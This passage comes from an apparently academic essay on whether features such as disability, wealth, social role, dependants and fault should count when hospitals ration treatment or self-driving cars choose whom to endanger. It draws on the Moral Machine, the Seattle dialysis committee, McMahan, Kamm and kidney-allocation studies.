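A doctor can defensibly ask whether a treatment is likely to save a patient, and a disability should count only if it changes the answer. To judge that, the doctor has to examine the patient rather than rely on a list of excluded diagnoses like Utah's. Counting how long a patient is expected to live is more controversial, though the case for it is strongest when one patient will die within weeks whatever the doctor does.

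Quality of life should probably count only when a patient will never regain consciousness. Savulescu and colleagues think profound cognitive impairment is arguably relevant too. They point out that infants with trisomy 18, a severe chromosomal disorder, are not offered heart transplants, partly because resources are limited. But few of these children live long, so the reason could be their short life expectancy rather than their quality of life.

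A car can hardly make any of these assessments. It may detect a wheelchair, but the person in it could have a broken ankle or a fatal disease, and the sensors can't detect how she feels about her life. Her chance of surviving a collision depends on her bones and heart as well as on the car's speed. The car can still slow down early when it detects a wheelchair, since the person in it may need longer to get out of the way.

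## Wealth, social status and social role

A car's sensors can detect a wheelchair, but not whether a pedestrian runs a company or is homeless. The Moral Machine's drawings made such differences obvious, and visitors took them into account when deciding whom to spare.

### Homeless people and executives

For the dilemmas about status, Awad and colleagues sorted characters into three levels of perceived "social value", without endorsing the ranking. The homeless person and the criminal were at the bottom, an ordinary man and woman in the middle, and executives, doctors and the pregnant woman at the top. Each dilemma set characters from a lower level against the same number from a higher one. The published effect compares only homeless people with executives, which the researchers thought was a cleaner measure of status. The effect is 0.35, which means about two thirds of answers spared the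 executives.

Even this comparison mixes wealth with other differences. An executive has more money than a homeless person, but also a higher rank, a job and a home, and visitors may also have guessed at each person's health, family or past. The clicks do not show which of these differences mattered.

Awad and colleagues also compared the size of the effect with economic inequality in 98 countries. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and rises as incomes become more unequal. Visitors from more unequal countries favoured executives more strongly. The researchers offer two explanations. People who see inequality every day may carry it over into their moral judgments, or a society's egalitarian norms may affect both how much inequality it tolerates and how its members answer the dilemmas. A correlation between countries is not enough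 to tell which explanation is right. Visitors from poor and unequal countries may also have been unusually well off, since they needed internet access. Whatever the cause, a car that followed each country's answers would tend to protect the rich most in the most unequal countries.

The accounts of wrongful discrimination largely agree that killing someone for being homeless is wrong, although they disagreed about killing a man for his sex. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, harm to homeless people counts for more because they are already badly off. Their poverty is no reason to discount their interests, so killing them for it also fails Eidelson's test. A public rule that cars should hit them first would demean them in Hellman's sense, and on Moreau's account it would help to keep them in a subordinate position. Many visitors may have felt something similar, since their most common slider setting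 treated both sides equally.

### Wealth, social worth and instrumental value

A visitor who spares an executive may be impressed by his money or position, or she may believe that he contributes more to society than a homeless person does, which is a judgment of his *social worth*. Another visitor may spare a doctor because of the patients the doctor could treat. If those patients are in the same emergency and need the doctor's particular skill, the doctor has *instrumental value*. Wealth, social worth and instrumental value do not always occur together. A retired banker may be rich without contributing much to society, and a badly paid care worker may have great instrumental value in an epidemic.

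Wealth has the weakest case of the three. It can benefit others, as when a rich man would have paid for a new ward if the hospital had saved his nephew, but it does not strengthen anyone's claim to be saved. A self-driving car that spared an executive would not bring about a donation like that.

### The Seattle committee

The best-known attempt to judge social worth took place in Seattle in the 1960s. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, had just become a long-term treatment. In January 1962, the physician Belding Scribner opened the world's first outpatient dialysis centre in the city. About 10,000 Americans were dying of kidney failure every year, far more than the centre could treat.

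*Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016) describes the selection procedure. Doctors first screened out patients who were medically or psychologically unsuitable, and a committee then chose among the rest. According to Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, the committee members were a pastor, a union leader, a homemaker, a lawyer, a doctor and a businessman. They chose ten of the first seventeen patients they considered, and the other seven died.

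The committee first excluded anyone who was over forty-five or could not afford the treatment. It then judged the social worth of the remaining patients by their sex, marital status, number of dependants, education, income, occupation, past performance and capacity to help others. It favoured parents, the educated and the employed. In University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, a former patient whom the committee accepted at nineteen recalls that the members received her information with her name blacked out. Hiding names can have done little to make the members impartial, because they still knew each patient's occupation and marital status.

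The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the ideal candidate as a man with a steady job, small children and a loving wife. Wives, people of colour, unmarried people and anyone artistic or slightly eccentric were at a disadvantage. The members had set out to judge patients' value to society, but they seem to have judged how closely each patient resembled a respectable citizen of Seattle.

The committee rejected fewer people than its reputation suggests. University of Washington Magazine cites an estimate that it accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable patients it considered between 1962 and 1967. Some people may well do more for others than their neighbours do, but nobody has a unit for measuring general value to society. To compare a married accountant with an unmarried composer, the members had to rely mostly on their own idea of a good life. A crowd of millions would average more people's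 ideas, but it would not have better evidence. Visitors to the Moral Machine had less evidence than the committee, because they saw only a drawing, while the committee had a file on each patient.

The committee met considerable opposition after *Life* magazine brought it to national attention in November 1962. Some critics thought ranking patients by social worth was an affront to equality. Others accepted that social worth could matter in principle but expected its use to do more harm than good. The practice ended mainly because the federal government agreed in 1972 to pay for the treatment of nearly everyone with kidney failure, which removed the need to choose between patients.

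Medical ethics has since turned against the criterion. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022) tells doctors to base such decisions on medical need, not social worth. The organisation that allocates donated organs in the United States considers urgency, prognosis, waiting time and distance from the organ, but not what the patient does for other people. But judgments of social worth can return when dialysis machines are scarce. *When will we ever learn*, from the American bioethics centre CBHD, reports that a committee in South Africa later applied social value criteria to 2,442 patients who needed dialysis.

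### Treating the nurse first

Whether someone has instrumental value is a narrower question, which a hospital can check. The American government's 2005 plan for an influenza pandemic put health workers and people who make vaccines and medicines first in line for vaccination. This priority can be justified without assuming that their lives matter more, because other patients will die if too many of these workers are ill at once.

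The expected benefit to those other patients is roughly

$$\Delta p \times L$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the treatment raises the chance that the worker is on duty when patients need her, and $L$ is the number of people who would die without her. Take an invented nurse whose work during the worst weeks of a pandemic would save two people. Without a vaccine she has a 20 per cent chance of missing those weeks, and with it a 5 per cent chance. Vaccinating her therefore saves 0.15 × 2, or 0.3 lives, on average among her patients. A healthy office worker who has to wait for his own dose might face an extra risk of death of one in a thousand. The case for vaccinating the nurse first is very strong.

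It is much weaker if she is already seriously ill and competing with the office worker for the last ventilator. Few people return to work within weeks of leaving intensive care. If she has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and returning to work in time, choosing her saves only 0.1 other lives on average, and the office worker loses his chance of survival. An ethicist interviewed in the University of Massachusetts' *Ethical questions in a pandemic* mentions that front-line staff could return to work as an argument for giving them priority, but has concerns about such policies.

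The argument for the nurse therefore holds only if she has a specific skill that people in the same emergency need, if both the treatment and people who can do her work are scarce, and if she is likely to return to work in time. If colleagues can cover all her shifts, $L$ is zero and she has no more instrumental value than the office worker.

A hospital could also give her priority as a reward. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed four values for rationing treatment. Rhodes's *Pandemic Justice* lists them as maximising benefits, equality, rewarding instrumental value and priority to the worst off, and objects that they are inconsistent with one another. The word "rewarding" also makes the reason for the priority unclear. MDedge's *Medical ethics in the time of COVID-19* treats priority for health workers as compensation for the danger they face, and raises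 the worry that they could become a privileged class. Compensation would justify priority for a nurse who caught the virus on the ward and will never work again, but instrumental value would not, because it concerns only what she can still do for others.

### Kamm's sore throat

A patient who loses a ventilator to a nurse could object that the hospital chose the nurse for the sake of people who do not need a ventilator. Frances Kamm holds that some benefits to third parties should not count when lives are at stake. *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution* (Cohen, 2012) describes her example, in which A and B are dying and there is only enough serum to save one of them. A needs slightly less, so saving A would leave enough to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be unjust to choose A for that reason, even if the spare serum could cure a million sore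 throats, and that A and B should have a lottery. However, she thinks it would count if the spare serum could save C's leg.

In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé explain the judgment by the 50 per cent chance of living that B would lose if a sore throat, rather than a coin toss, were used to break the tie. A benefit can break the tie only if it is serious enough to outweigh that chance. Curing any number of sore throats is not, but saving a hand or a leg may be, even if one should never let a person die to save legs. Bourguignon and Mossé are less certain about cases with many patients. If a hundred people need one dose, each has a fair chance of only 1 per cent. Such a small chance may be easier to outweigh, or it may still matter a great deal because so many people would lose it.

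Broome objects that if headaches never counted against lives, Britain's National Health Service should stop paying for millions of headache pills, because the money could save someone's life. Kamm partly answers this in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*. Each person can reasonably accept a tiny risk of death for relief from headaches, and a community may let its members take that risk even though somebody will eventually die. This does not settle what others owe to a particular dying person whom they could still save.

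Kamm's principle weakens the case for favouring the executive more than the case for favouring the nurse. If his company makes slightly better telephones, thousands of people gain a little, but none of them gains anything comparable to a life. Du Toit and Millum suggest that this may be one reason why it seems unfair to treat employed patients before unemployed ones for the sake of the economy. The nurse's patients could die, and so could the five people a surgeon will save if she recovers, so the sore throat example gives no reason to ignore them.

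But Kamm has another reason for hesitating over the surgeon. She imagines a doctor and a janitor who need the same medicine. If the doctor survives, he can save someone else from a different illness, and the janitor cannot. Kamm thinks this difference "need not be sufficient reason to deny equal chances" to the two men. The doctor's future patient needs the doctor but does not need the medicine. In her earlier work, Kamm argued that refusing the janitor the medicine because he is not useful treats him merely as a means.

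A blog post, *Direct vs indirect beneficiaries* (2012), replies that the doctor's and the janitor's lives matter equally for their own sake, but that the doctor is also a means of saving another person, whose life matters just as much. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord replaces the doctor with a machine that saves several people if someone puts the medicine into it. That would be an ordinary choice between saving more people and saving fewer, and it is hard to see why those lives should stop counting when a doctor saves them instead of a machine.

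Du Toit and Millum make a similar comparison. In the first version, one dose could save either C alone or both D and E, who need half each. In the second, the whole dose could save either C or D, and E is D's sick child, who will die without her mother's care. C seems to have the same complaint in both versions, if he has one at all. This is a good reply to Kamm, but it doesn't answer Taurek's objection to counting numbers.

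The reply also makes it harder to explain why the lives must belong to the same emergency. Du Toit and Millum see no moral difference between a child who has her parent's disease and a child who has another fatal one. The best defence of the condition is practical. In ordinary times another surgeon would usually operate on the five patients, so saving their surgeon would not save five more people. When an emergency has overwhelmed the hospital, there may be nobody to replace her. Without the condition, the argument would also apply to almost every job, since farmers and road engineers save lives in the long run. A committee that tried to count all such effects would again be judging social worth.

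### Parents and other dependants

Losing a parent is a far greater harm to a small child than a sore throat, and probably greater than losing a leg, so Kamm's principle does not exclude the parent. If a child will die without the parent, the child's life should count as E's does. Persad and du Toit (2019), in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, discuss a less extreme case, in which treating a new mother's infection also makes her baby less likely to catch it.

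Usually, though, the children will survive and someone else will bring them up. A general rule in favour of parents would lower the chances of childless people, including those who wanted children and could not have them. It would also be hard to apply fairly, because an unmarried woman may be the only carer of a disabled brother, and a father of three may not have seen his children for years. The Seattle committee gave credit for dependants but apparently not for being the wife who looked after them, which suggests it was thinking about wages more than care.

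To do better, a hospital would have to investigate patients' family lives while the patients were dying. It could reasonably favour parents only when a dependant's own survival is at stake, and enter other parents in the same lottery as everyone else. A car could hardly recognise a parent unless a child was beside her, and then the child would already count as one of the people at risk.

### Who counts as essential

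Doctors who help write a triage rule may readily believe that doctors are essential, but a ward also needs cleaners, porters and clean sheets. Du Toit and Millum compare a vaccine manufacturer with a man in the laundry business, and treat only the manufacturer's work as helping against influenza. If the man runs the hospital's laundry, the contrast is much less clear. A fairer list would name the tasks without which beds would close, whatever the rank of the people who do them. Kamm's janitor might even come before the doctor if the doctor is a dermatologist and only the janitor can keep the oxygen supply running.

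Skills are also linked to class. A surgeon has probably had a good education and income, and priority for treatment would be one more advantage. Du Toit and Millum accept that this may compound an unfair inequality if the other patient is a poor labourer, but not if he is a millionaire on holiday. Counting benefits to others can also help poorer people. Manual labourers miss more work because of a physical disability than office workers do, so the benefits to their families are a reason to offer them rehabilitation first. If a hospital ignores that a patient is her household's only earner, it may push a poor family further into poverty.

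These examples show that counting benefits to others does not always favour the rich, but they do not show how often it does. In Seattle it seems to have favoured people with conventional, comfortable lives. A short list of tasks should avoid this bias better than a general judgment of worth, because many essential workers in a pandemic are badly paid. The patients a nurse saves may also be poor, and they too have a claim to fair treatment. A hospital that uses such a list should still check the incomes of the people the list favours, and drop any task that colleagues could cover.

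### The doctor on the crossing

The published status effect does not include doctors, but visitors to the Moral Machine spared doctors more readily than any other adult except the pregnant woman. They may have favoured doctors over executives because they were thinking of the doctors' patients.

Suppose a car with failed brakes must hit either a doctor or a shop assistant, both crossing lawfully. On the website, a crash leaves no injured survivors, so nobody would need the doctor's skill. In a real crash, she might help the injured until an ambulance arrived, but so might a shop assistant with first-aid training, and the doctor may be a radiologist who has not bandaged anyone for years. If she died, most of her future patients would find another doctor. The remaining reason to favour her is the public's respect for her profession, which is a judgment of social worth.

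The case for favouring her is stronger if she is walking to an overwhelmed hospital where nobody can replace her. Other lives then depend on hers, and a health service should take that into account when distributing vaccines. But a car cannot detect this without identifying pedestrians, perhaps from their phones, and looking up their jobs and shifts. A system that could do that might look up their wealth just as easily. In Germany, the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics would rule it out anyway. Traffic law has a simpler way to protect people whose work is urgent. Drivers must give way to an ambulance on an emergency call, whoever is inside it, but they owe no special priority to a paramedic walking home.

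## Fault and responsibility for the danger

The doctor and the shop assistant on the crossing were both obeying the signal. If the shop assistant had stepped out on red, many people would want the car to hit him rather than the doctor, because of what he did and not because of his job. People at fault could usually have acted differently, whereas nobody chooses to be old or male. No anti-discrimination list protects fault, and in Bigman and Gray's second study it was the only personal feature that a majority wanted cars to consider.

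Surveys often mix different kinds of fault, each of which needs its own argument. The Moral Machine showed pedestrians crossing on red, but its characters also included a criminal, who may have done nothing wrong on the road. Transplant surveys cover patients' drinking as well as their criminal records.

| What the person did | Example | Main argument for counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Created this danger | Stepped into the road against the light | People who create a risk are liable to bear it |
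| Caused their own need | Drank heavily before liver failure | Luck egalitarianism |
| Did wrong on another occasion | Robbed a shop ten years ago | Desert |

### Liability to harm

The argument from liability starts with self-defence. McMahan (2007), in *Justice and Liability in Organ Allocation*, imagines a man rushing at you with a meat cleaver. You may kill him if nothing else will save you, and McMahan asks why this doesn't wrong him. The threat he poses isn't enough to explain it, because you also threaten him when you defend yourself, and that doesn't give him a right to kill you. He doesn't have to be blameworthy either, since you could still defend yourself if someone had forced him to attack by threatening him with torture. But if a villain has slipped him a drug that takes over his body while he watches in dismay, he is as innocent as a bystander, and you may kill the villain instead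 if that would stop the attack.

McMahan concludes that people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat become *liable* to harm, meaning that the harm does not wrong them. Responsibility comes in degrees, so liability does too.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, applies a similar idea to traffic. Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. She has no time to brake, but she could steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not, although three people will probably die instead of one. The three took a risk voluntarily, could have foreseen the danger and had a reasonable alternative, so it would be unfair to make Sven bear the consequences, even though the three do not deserve to die.

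The example doesn't isolate fault, because Sven is safe unless Ricky steers towards him. The German Ethics Commission would protect him for that reason alone, even if someone had pushed the three men over the wall. Kauppinen cannot give that reason, since he thinks a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should steer towards the one. A better test of fault is a skidding truck that will hit either Sven or the three men, whatever Ricky does. Fault alone would then have to outweigh two extra deaths, and it is much less obvious that it does.

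### Jaywalking and death

Death is far out of proportion to crossing on red, which is not generally an offence in Britain. McMahan would answer that nobody is punishing the pedestrian. He would say that if one of two people has to die, even modest responsibility is enough to decide which, because otherwise the whole harm falls on someone with no responsibility.

But McMahan takes a different view when the harm can be shared. He considers a reckless driver and an innocent patient who could both survive with part of the same donated liver. He thinks the innocent patient should get the larger part but may not demand all of it and let the driver die. A car that must hit one of two pedestrians could similarly share the risk between them, giving the one who crossed on red a 60 per cent chance of being hit and the other 40 per cent. A defender of the stricter rule can reply that sharing the risk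 does not share the harm, since one of them still dies. Even so, a small change in the odds suits a small fault better than a rule that kills the jaywalker every time.

The Moral Machine exaggerates how much crossing on red contributes to the danger. In its scenarios the car's brakes have failed, so it would hit a pedestrian in its path whatever colour the light was. A pedestrian who crosses on red should expect traffic, but the car is the main cause of the danger. The carmaker could hardly defend a rule that makes that pedestrian suffer for the carmaker's faulty brakes.

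Many people who are in the road when they shouldn't be are not at fault. A four-year-old chasing a ball cannot foresee the danger, and a woman running from an attacker has no reasonable alternative. A wheelchair user or an old man with a stick may have started crossing on green and been too slow to finish. If a car's software treated everyone crossing on red as at fault, it would penalise slow walkers, and so in effect penalise age and disability. The software could make an exception for children, but weighing adults' conduct and not children's might breach Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

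*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes working software that assesses responsibility. The software calculates the area that each road user could physically reach without breaking traffic rules. A road user counts as not responsible for a possible collision inside that area, but may be responsible for one outside the legal part. This is a sensible test of where someone ought to be, but it does not account for whether she was escaping an attacker.

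Kauppinen thinks human drivers have an advantage over self-driving cars in judging responsibility. In his example, the driver, Ricky, can tell from the men's appearance and the time of year that they are students coming from a party. Kauppinen takes this advantage as a reason, though not a decisive one, to keep self-driving cars out of places where they would often meet people. The advantage seems doubtful in an emergency. A driver with half a second to react is more likely to swerve by reflex than to judge anyone's responsibility, and if she does judge by appearance, she may mistake a shabbily dressed man for a drunk.

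A rule about crossing may also burden poorer people more. Where a poor district has wide roads and few crossings, residents have to choose between a long detour and a risk. A resident who crosses illegally to catch a bus to work has a worse alternative than someone who does the same in a suburb with a crossing on every corner. A car's sensors would detect the same conduct in both cases, but on Kauppinen's own conditions the resident of the poor district is less responsible.

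Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that counting responsibility will discourage people from stepping out in front of self-driving cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. Such behaviour is a real problem, but people who aren't deterred by the risk of a collision are unlikely to be deterred by a rule in the car's software.

### The passenger, the pedestrian and the man on the pavement

Suppose a woman orders a self-driving car to take her and her six-year-old son to a restaurant. A pedestrian crosses illegally in front of it, too close for the car to stop. The car can hit the pedestrian, swerve into a concrete barrier or mount the pavement and hit a man waiting for a bus. The German rule protects people who are not involved in creating the risks of traffic, so we need to know which of these people are involved.

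| Person | Chose to create a risk | Could foresee it | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother in the car | Yes, by ordering the car | Only as a remote possibility | Probably, such as a train |
| Pedestrian | Yes, by stepping out | Yes, as a likely danger | Yes, waiting |
| Son in the car | No | No | No |
| Man on the pavement | No | No | He does not need one |

Being "involved" should require some responsibility for the danger, because the moral reason to protect the man is that he did nothing to create it. On this reading, the man and the boy are not involved, but the mother and the pedestrian are. Two other readings would count the man as involved and don't explain why he deserves protection. If "involved" meant only being a cause of the situation, he would qualify because he happened to stand where the car might go. If it meant being a road user, he would qualify because he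 is waiting for a bus.

Many people will find the argument for the mother's responsibility harsh. McMahan imagines a driver who maintains his car well and drives carefully, but loses control in a freak accident. McMahan holds that the driver is liable to some degree, because he chose an activity that he knew could kill someone. Kauppinen concludes that designers should normally program a self-driving car so that its user bears a higher risk than an innocent outsider. He makes an exception for someone who has to drive, for example to take a heart attack victim to hospital.

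*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* observes, however, that philosophers widely assume driving to be a permissible way of imposing risk. The mother did nothing wrong, and she may have chosen a self-driving car because it was safer for everyone. That weakens the case for making her die in place of the pedestrian, but she is still more involved than the man at the bus stop, because she benefits from the trip while he only bears its risk.

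So the car should not hit the man. Comparing the mother with the pedestrian is harder. The mother created a remote risk by bringing a heavy machine onto the road, and the pedestrian turned that risk into an emergency. If both had the same chance of dying, the pedestrian would seem more responsible, because she could easily have waited. But crashing the car into the barrier would also endanger the boy inside, who has no responsibility for the danger. A rule that always sacrifices the occupants would not account for this.

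In a real crash, the difference in risk would usually matter more than fault or responsibility. Suppose the pedestrian has a 40 per cent chance of dying if the car hits her, while the mother and her son, who have belts and airbags, each have a 1 per cent chance of dying if it hits the barrier. Hitting the barrier would then cause 0.02 deaths on average, compared with 0.40 for hitting the pedestrian. To justify hitting her because she was at fault, the engineer would have to value her life at less than a twentieth of either of theirs.

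A car may still favour its passengers even if nobody decided that it should. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that recent planning methods minimise risk only from the car's perspective. It proposes a method that can switch to the perspectives of other road users, and finds that their risk generally differs from the car's and may rise as the car's falls. An engineer who has not compared these risks therefore cannot be sure that the car protects pedestrians.

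### Causing one's own need

Luck egalitarians believe that inequalities are unfair if they result from luck, but can be fair if they result from choices for which people are responsible. They may think that a patient who ruined her own liver by drinking has a weaker claim to a new one than someone born with a liver disease. Albertsen (2017), in *Priority to Organ Donors*, considers a similar defence of Israel's scheme for giving registered donors priority when they need an organ. The argument is that people who refuse to register help to cause the shortage from which they later suffer. Early reports suggested that the scheme had increased donation.

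McMahan reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to liability. In his example, two patients need the same liver. The first caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion as a child, and the second wrecked his liver by driving recklessly and crashing, without hurting anyone else. McMahan argues that the hepatitis patient should get the liver because, although each patient's need could keep the other from getting it, only the driver is responsible for putting them in competition. He thinks the same reasoning gives alcoholics a weaker claim than patients who did nothing to cause their disease.

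Calling the driver a threat to the hepatitis patient seems strained, since he takes nothing that already belongs to her. The argument would also count against people we admire. Suppose a man voluntarily gave a kidney to his sister, knowing the risk, and his remaining kidney has now failed, so his choice has put him in the queue. Almost nobody would move him down the list. A defender of the argument can say that he had a good reason to take the risk, whereas the drinker did not. But the hospital would then have to judge patients' reasons as well as their choices, including those of boxers, mountaineers and women who went through with dangerous pregnancies.

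Addiction makes a drinker less responsible. McMahan replies that it does not remove responsibility entirely, because many alcoholics stop and others could with a strong enough incentive. Both points are probably true, but the ability to stop depends on circumstances people don't choose. A lawyer with a patient family and access to a private clinic has a better chance of stopping than a cleaner who works nights and has neither. A hospital that considered only how long each had drunk would ignore this difference.

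McMahan grants that responsibility cannot guide transplant policy in general, because doctors would have to find out what each patient did, whether it caused the disease and how much control the patient had. They could limit the test to clear cases such as alcoholic liver disease, but then alcoholics could fairly complain that overweight heart patients face no such test. McMahan does not answer this complaint and claims only that responsibility is morally relevant.

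The philosopher Jeanette Kennett finds no hard evidence that the threat of losing treatment changes people's choices about their health. If it does not, she argues, refusing treatment is in effect retributive punishment, which doctors should not impose. She also argues that sorting patients into the deserving and undeserving worsens existing health inequalities.

### What people say about kidneys

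Kennett's essay appears in *Responsibility and Healthcare* (2024), edited by Davies, De Marco and colleagues. Lok Chan and three colleagues report two experiments in the same book, in "Should Responsibility Affect Who Gets a Kidney?"

The first had 188 participants, recruited online, who read about pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug abuse, smoking or unhealthy eating, and the kidney always went to patient A. Participants rated on a five-point scale how responsible B was for the behaviour, for the disease and for not getting the kidney. B stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis in half the cases and continued in the rest. Stopping lowered B's rated responsibility for not getting the kidney by 0.79 points on average, but had no significant effect on the other two ratings. It also reduced the number of participants who held B responsible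 for not getting the kidney from 135 to 88.

It makes sense to blame people more for ignoring a clear warning. But patients who cannot stop even when a doctor tells them their life depends on it may well be the most severely addicted, so the participants were probably harshest on some of the people with the least control.

The second experiment tested whether what patients knew mattered. The 445 participants read about drinking, drug abuse and smoking, and this time they decided who got the kidney. In every case, B had stopped and had the same prospects as A, so predictions of relapse or a shorter life gave no reason to prefer A. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that it would be B's own fault if A got the kidney because of B's behaviour.

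| What B knew about the risk to the kidneys | Gave the kidney to A | Chose at random | B's own fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew | 71% | 23% | 5.13 |
| Did not know, but could easily have found out | 70% | 28% | 4.77 |
| Did not know and had no easy way to find out | 62% | 37% | 4.57 |

Chan and colleagues infer that people consider what someone actually knew when they assign fault, but what that person could have known when they allocate the kidney. The bottom row of the table is more troubling than they suggest, because 62 per cent gave the kidney to A even when B had no easy way of knowing the risk to the kidneys. Only nine percentage points of support depended on what B could have known. Participants may have assumed that B knew drinking and smoking were unhealthy in general, which Chan and colleagues admit the study did not separate from knowing about kidneys. Or they may have thought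 less of people who drink, smoke or take drugs. A judgment aggregated from such choices would penalise patients who were hardly at fault.

A larger survey also found that the cause of a patient's illness matters. Sylvester and Haeder (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, questioned 4,177 Americans in March and April 2022 about patients with four conditions. According to DB Recovery Resources' *Does someone with AUD deserve a new liver?*, people with alcohol problems came last. The researchers also varied the patients' race and ethnicity to see whether these affected who seemed deserving.

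People's views may also be less settled than a percentage suggests. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty Americans about who should get a kidney. The participants disagreed about which features mattered, and four changed their minds during the interview. Ten used thresholds or other rules that gave a feature more weight at some levels than at others. Someone might, for example, ignore a daily glass of wine but not a daily bottle. Giving every drink the same weight would misrepresent such a person, even if it predicted most of her answers.

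### A criminal record

Chan and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that many people would also count a violent criminal record against a patient. The usual argument is desert, the idea that someone who has seriously wronged others should get fewer good things.

McMahan's own view shows how this differs from liability. He imagines that a convicted murderer and a thoroughly nice man need the same donor liver. The murderer caught hepatitis C from a transfusion as a child, while the nice man destroyed his liver in one uncharacteristic bout of reckless driving. If responsibility for one's own need decides the matter, the murderer should get the liver. McMahan accepts that his argument points this way, but his intuition, for which he gives no argument, is that the nice man should have it, all things considered.

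Chan and colleagues defend counting responsibility for kidney disease by distinguishing triage from punishment. A court punishes an offender whether or not anyone else benefits, whereas a doctor refuses a patient a kidney only because another patient needs it. This is a fair defence of counting a patient's drinking, but not of counting a criminal record. A murderer's crime did nothing to cause the kidney shortage, so the only reason left to count it is that he deserves worse than other people. A court has already decided what he deserves, after a trial, and sentenced him to prison. If a hospital then lets him die because of his crime, it increases that sentence without giving him a hearing. It also relies on criminal records, which depend partly on whom the police choose to stop and who can afford a good lawyer.

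A crime does matter if it caused the present emergency. Suppose a gunman and the man he shot without provocation arrive at a hospital that has one free operating theatre, and both will die without surgery. The gunman is responsible for his victim's need, and McMahan's argument for treating the victim first is strong. But a surgeon will seldom know who shot first, and she should not delay an operation to find out.

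### A weight or a tie-break

If an engineer decides to count responsibility for creating a danger, she can give it a weight in every decision or use it only when other considerations are balanced. Geisslinger and colleagues use a weight. Their software calculates the risk $R_i$ to each person as the chance of a collision times the harm it would do, ignoring age, sex and quality of life. It then discounts the risk to anyone responsible for the danger. The discounted average for $n$ people is, in effect,

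$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)R_i$$

where $r_i$ is 0 for someone with no responsibility and is always below 1, so that the car never ignores anyone's life completely. Other parts of the calculation favour equal risks and limit the worst possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount for breaking a traffic rule to future research.

Leaving out those other parts, we can apply the formula to the skidding truck that must hit either Sven or the three students. If everyone it hits will die, the students count for $3(1-r)$ and Sven for 1, so the truck hits the students only if the discount $r$ is more than two thirds. To save Sven this way, a programmer would have to count each student's life at less than a third of his, which is far too large a discount for a moment of carelessness.

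Even a small discount for fault can lead to more deaths. Suppose a car must hit either a jaywalker, who would have a 50 per cent chance of dying, or a lawful pedestrian, who would have a 47 per cent chance. A discount of 0.1 reduces the jaywalker's 50 to 45, which is below the pedestrian's 47, so the car hits the jaywalker. In a hundred such accidents, three more people die on average than if the car had ignored fault.

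A tie-break avoids this problem, but a computer that calculates risks to several decimal places will almost never find an exact tie. The engineer would have to treat risks as equal when they differ by less than the sensors' margin of error. Within that margin, she could make the car more likely to hit an adult who had clearly created the danger, and toss a coin if there was any doubt about who had created it. The car would also need a separate rule against swerving into uninvolved people, because no reasonable discount would stop it from hitting Sven to save a group.

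The case for using fault as a tie-break is weaker in a hospital. When two patients have equal prospects, a doctor could in principle favour the one who did not cause her own disease. But the doctor would have to be sure how far a patient was to blame for years of her own behaviour, and addiction and poverty make that nearly impossible. A lottery between the two patients is safer. If heavy drinking makes a transplant likely to fail, that should count as a medical reason, but it needs its own evidence. Many transplant programmes require alcoholic patients to abstain for six months first, partly because they fear relapse and partly because they hold the patients responsible for the disease. Many of those patients die before the six months are over.

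## How a feature is excluded from a combined verdict, and how it returns through proxies

Suppose a hospital accepts that doctors cannot judge how far patients are to blame for their illnesses, and wants its rule for allocating kidneys to ignore drinking. If the rule comes from a crowd's judgments, the simplest method is not to tell the crowd which patients drank. Somebody still has to decide which features the crowd may see, and Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, left that decision to the public too.

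### A crowd chooses the features

In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible with them trade donors. A computer searches for the set of trades, called a matching, that produces the most transplants, and several matchings may tie. For example, one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can trade with only one of the other two, so one type B patient must keep waiting. Ordinary exchange software chooses between the two type B patients arbitrarily.

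Freedman and colleagues wanted to use public judgment to break such ties. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded those that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
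|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |

Only the top three categories went on to the next stage, because support fell sharply after them. Race did not qualify, since most participants found using it unacceptable.

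The figure for age is probably too high, because the question gave age as an example of what a policy might consider. The low figures are just as doubtful, because people listed whatever came to mind. Freedman and colleagues think that perhaps thirty of them would have accepted criminal records as a factor if asked directly.

Every category in the table also has more supporters than opponents, including contribution to society, the Seattle committee's criterion. That category was left out of the rule because few people thought of it, and nobody had to give a reason against it. It might have become part of the rule with a longer list or a more direct question.

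When a crowd decides which features its own verdict may use, the first survey can identify only the biases that people reject when they think about them in general, as many Moral Machine visitors did with social status. To exclude a bias that people endorse, the organisers need a standard that does not come from the same public.

### From choices to scores

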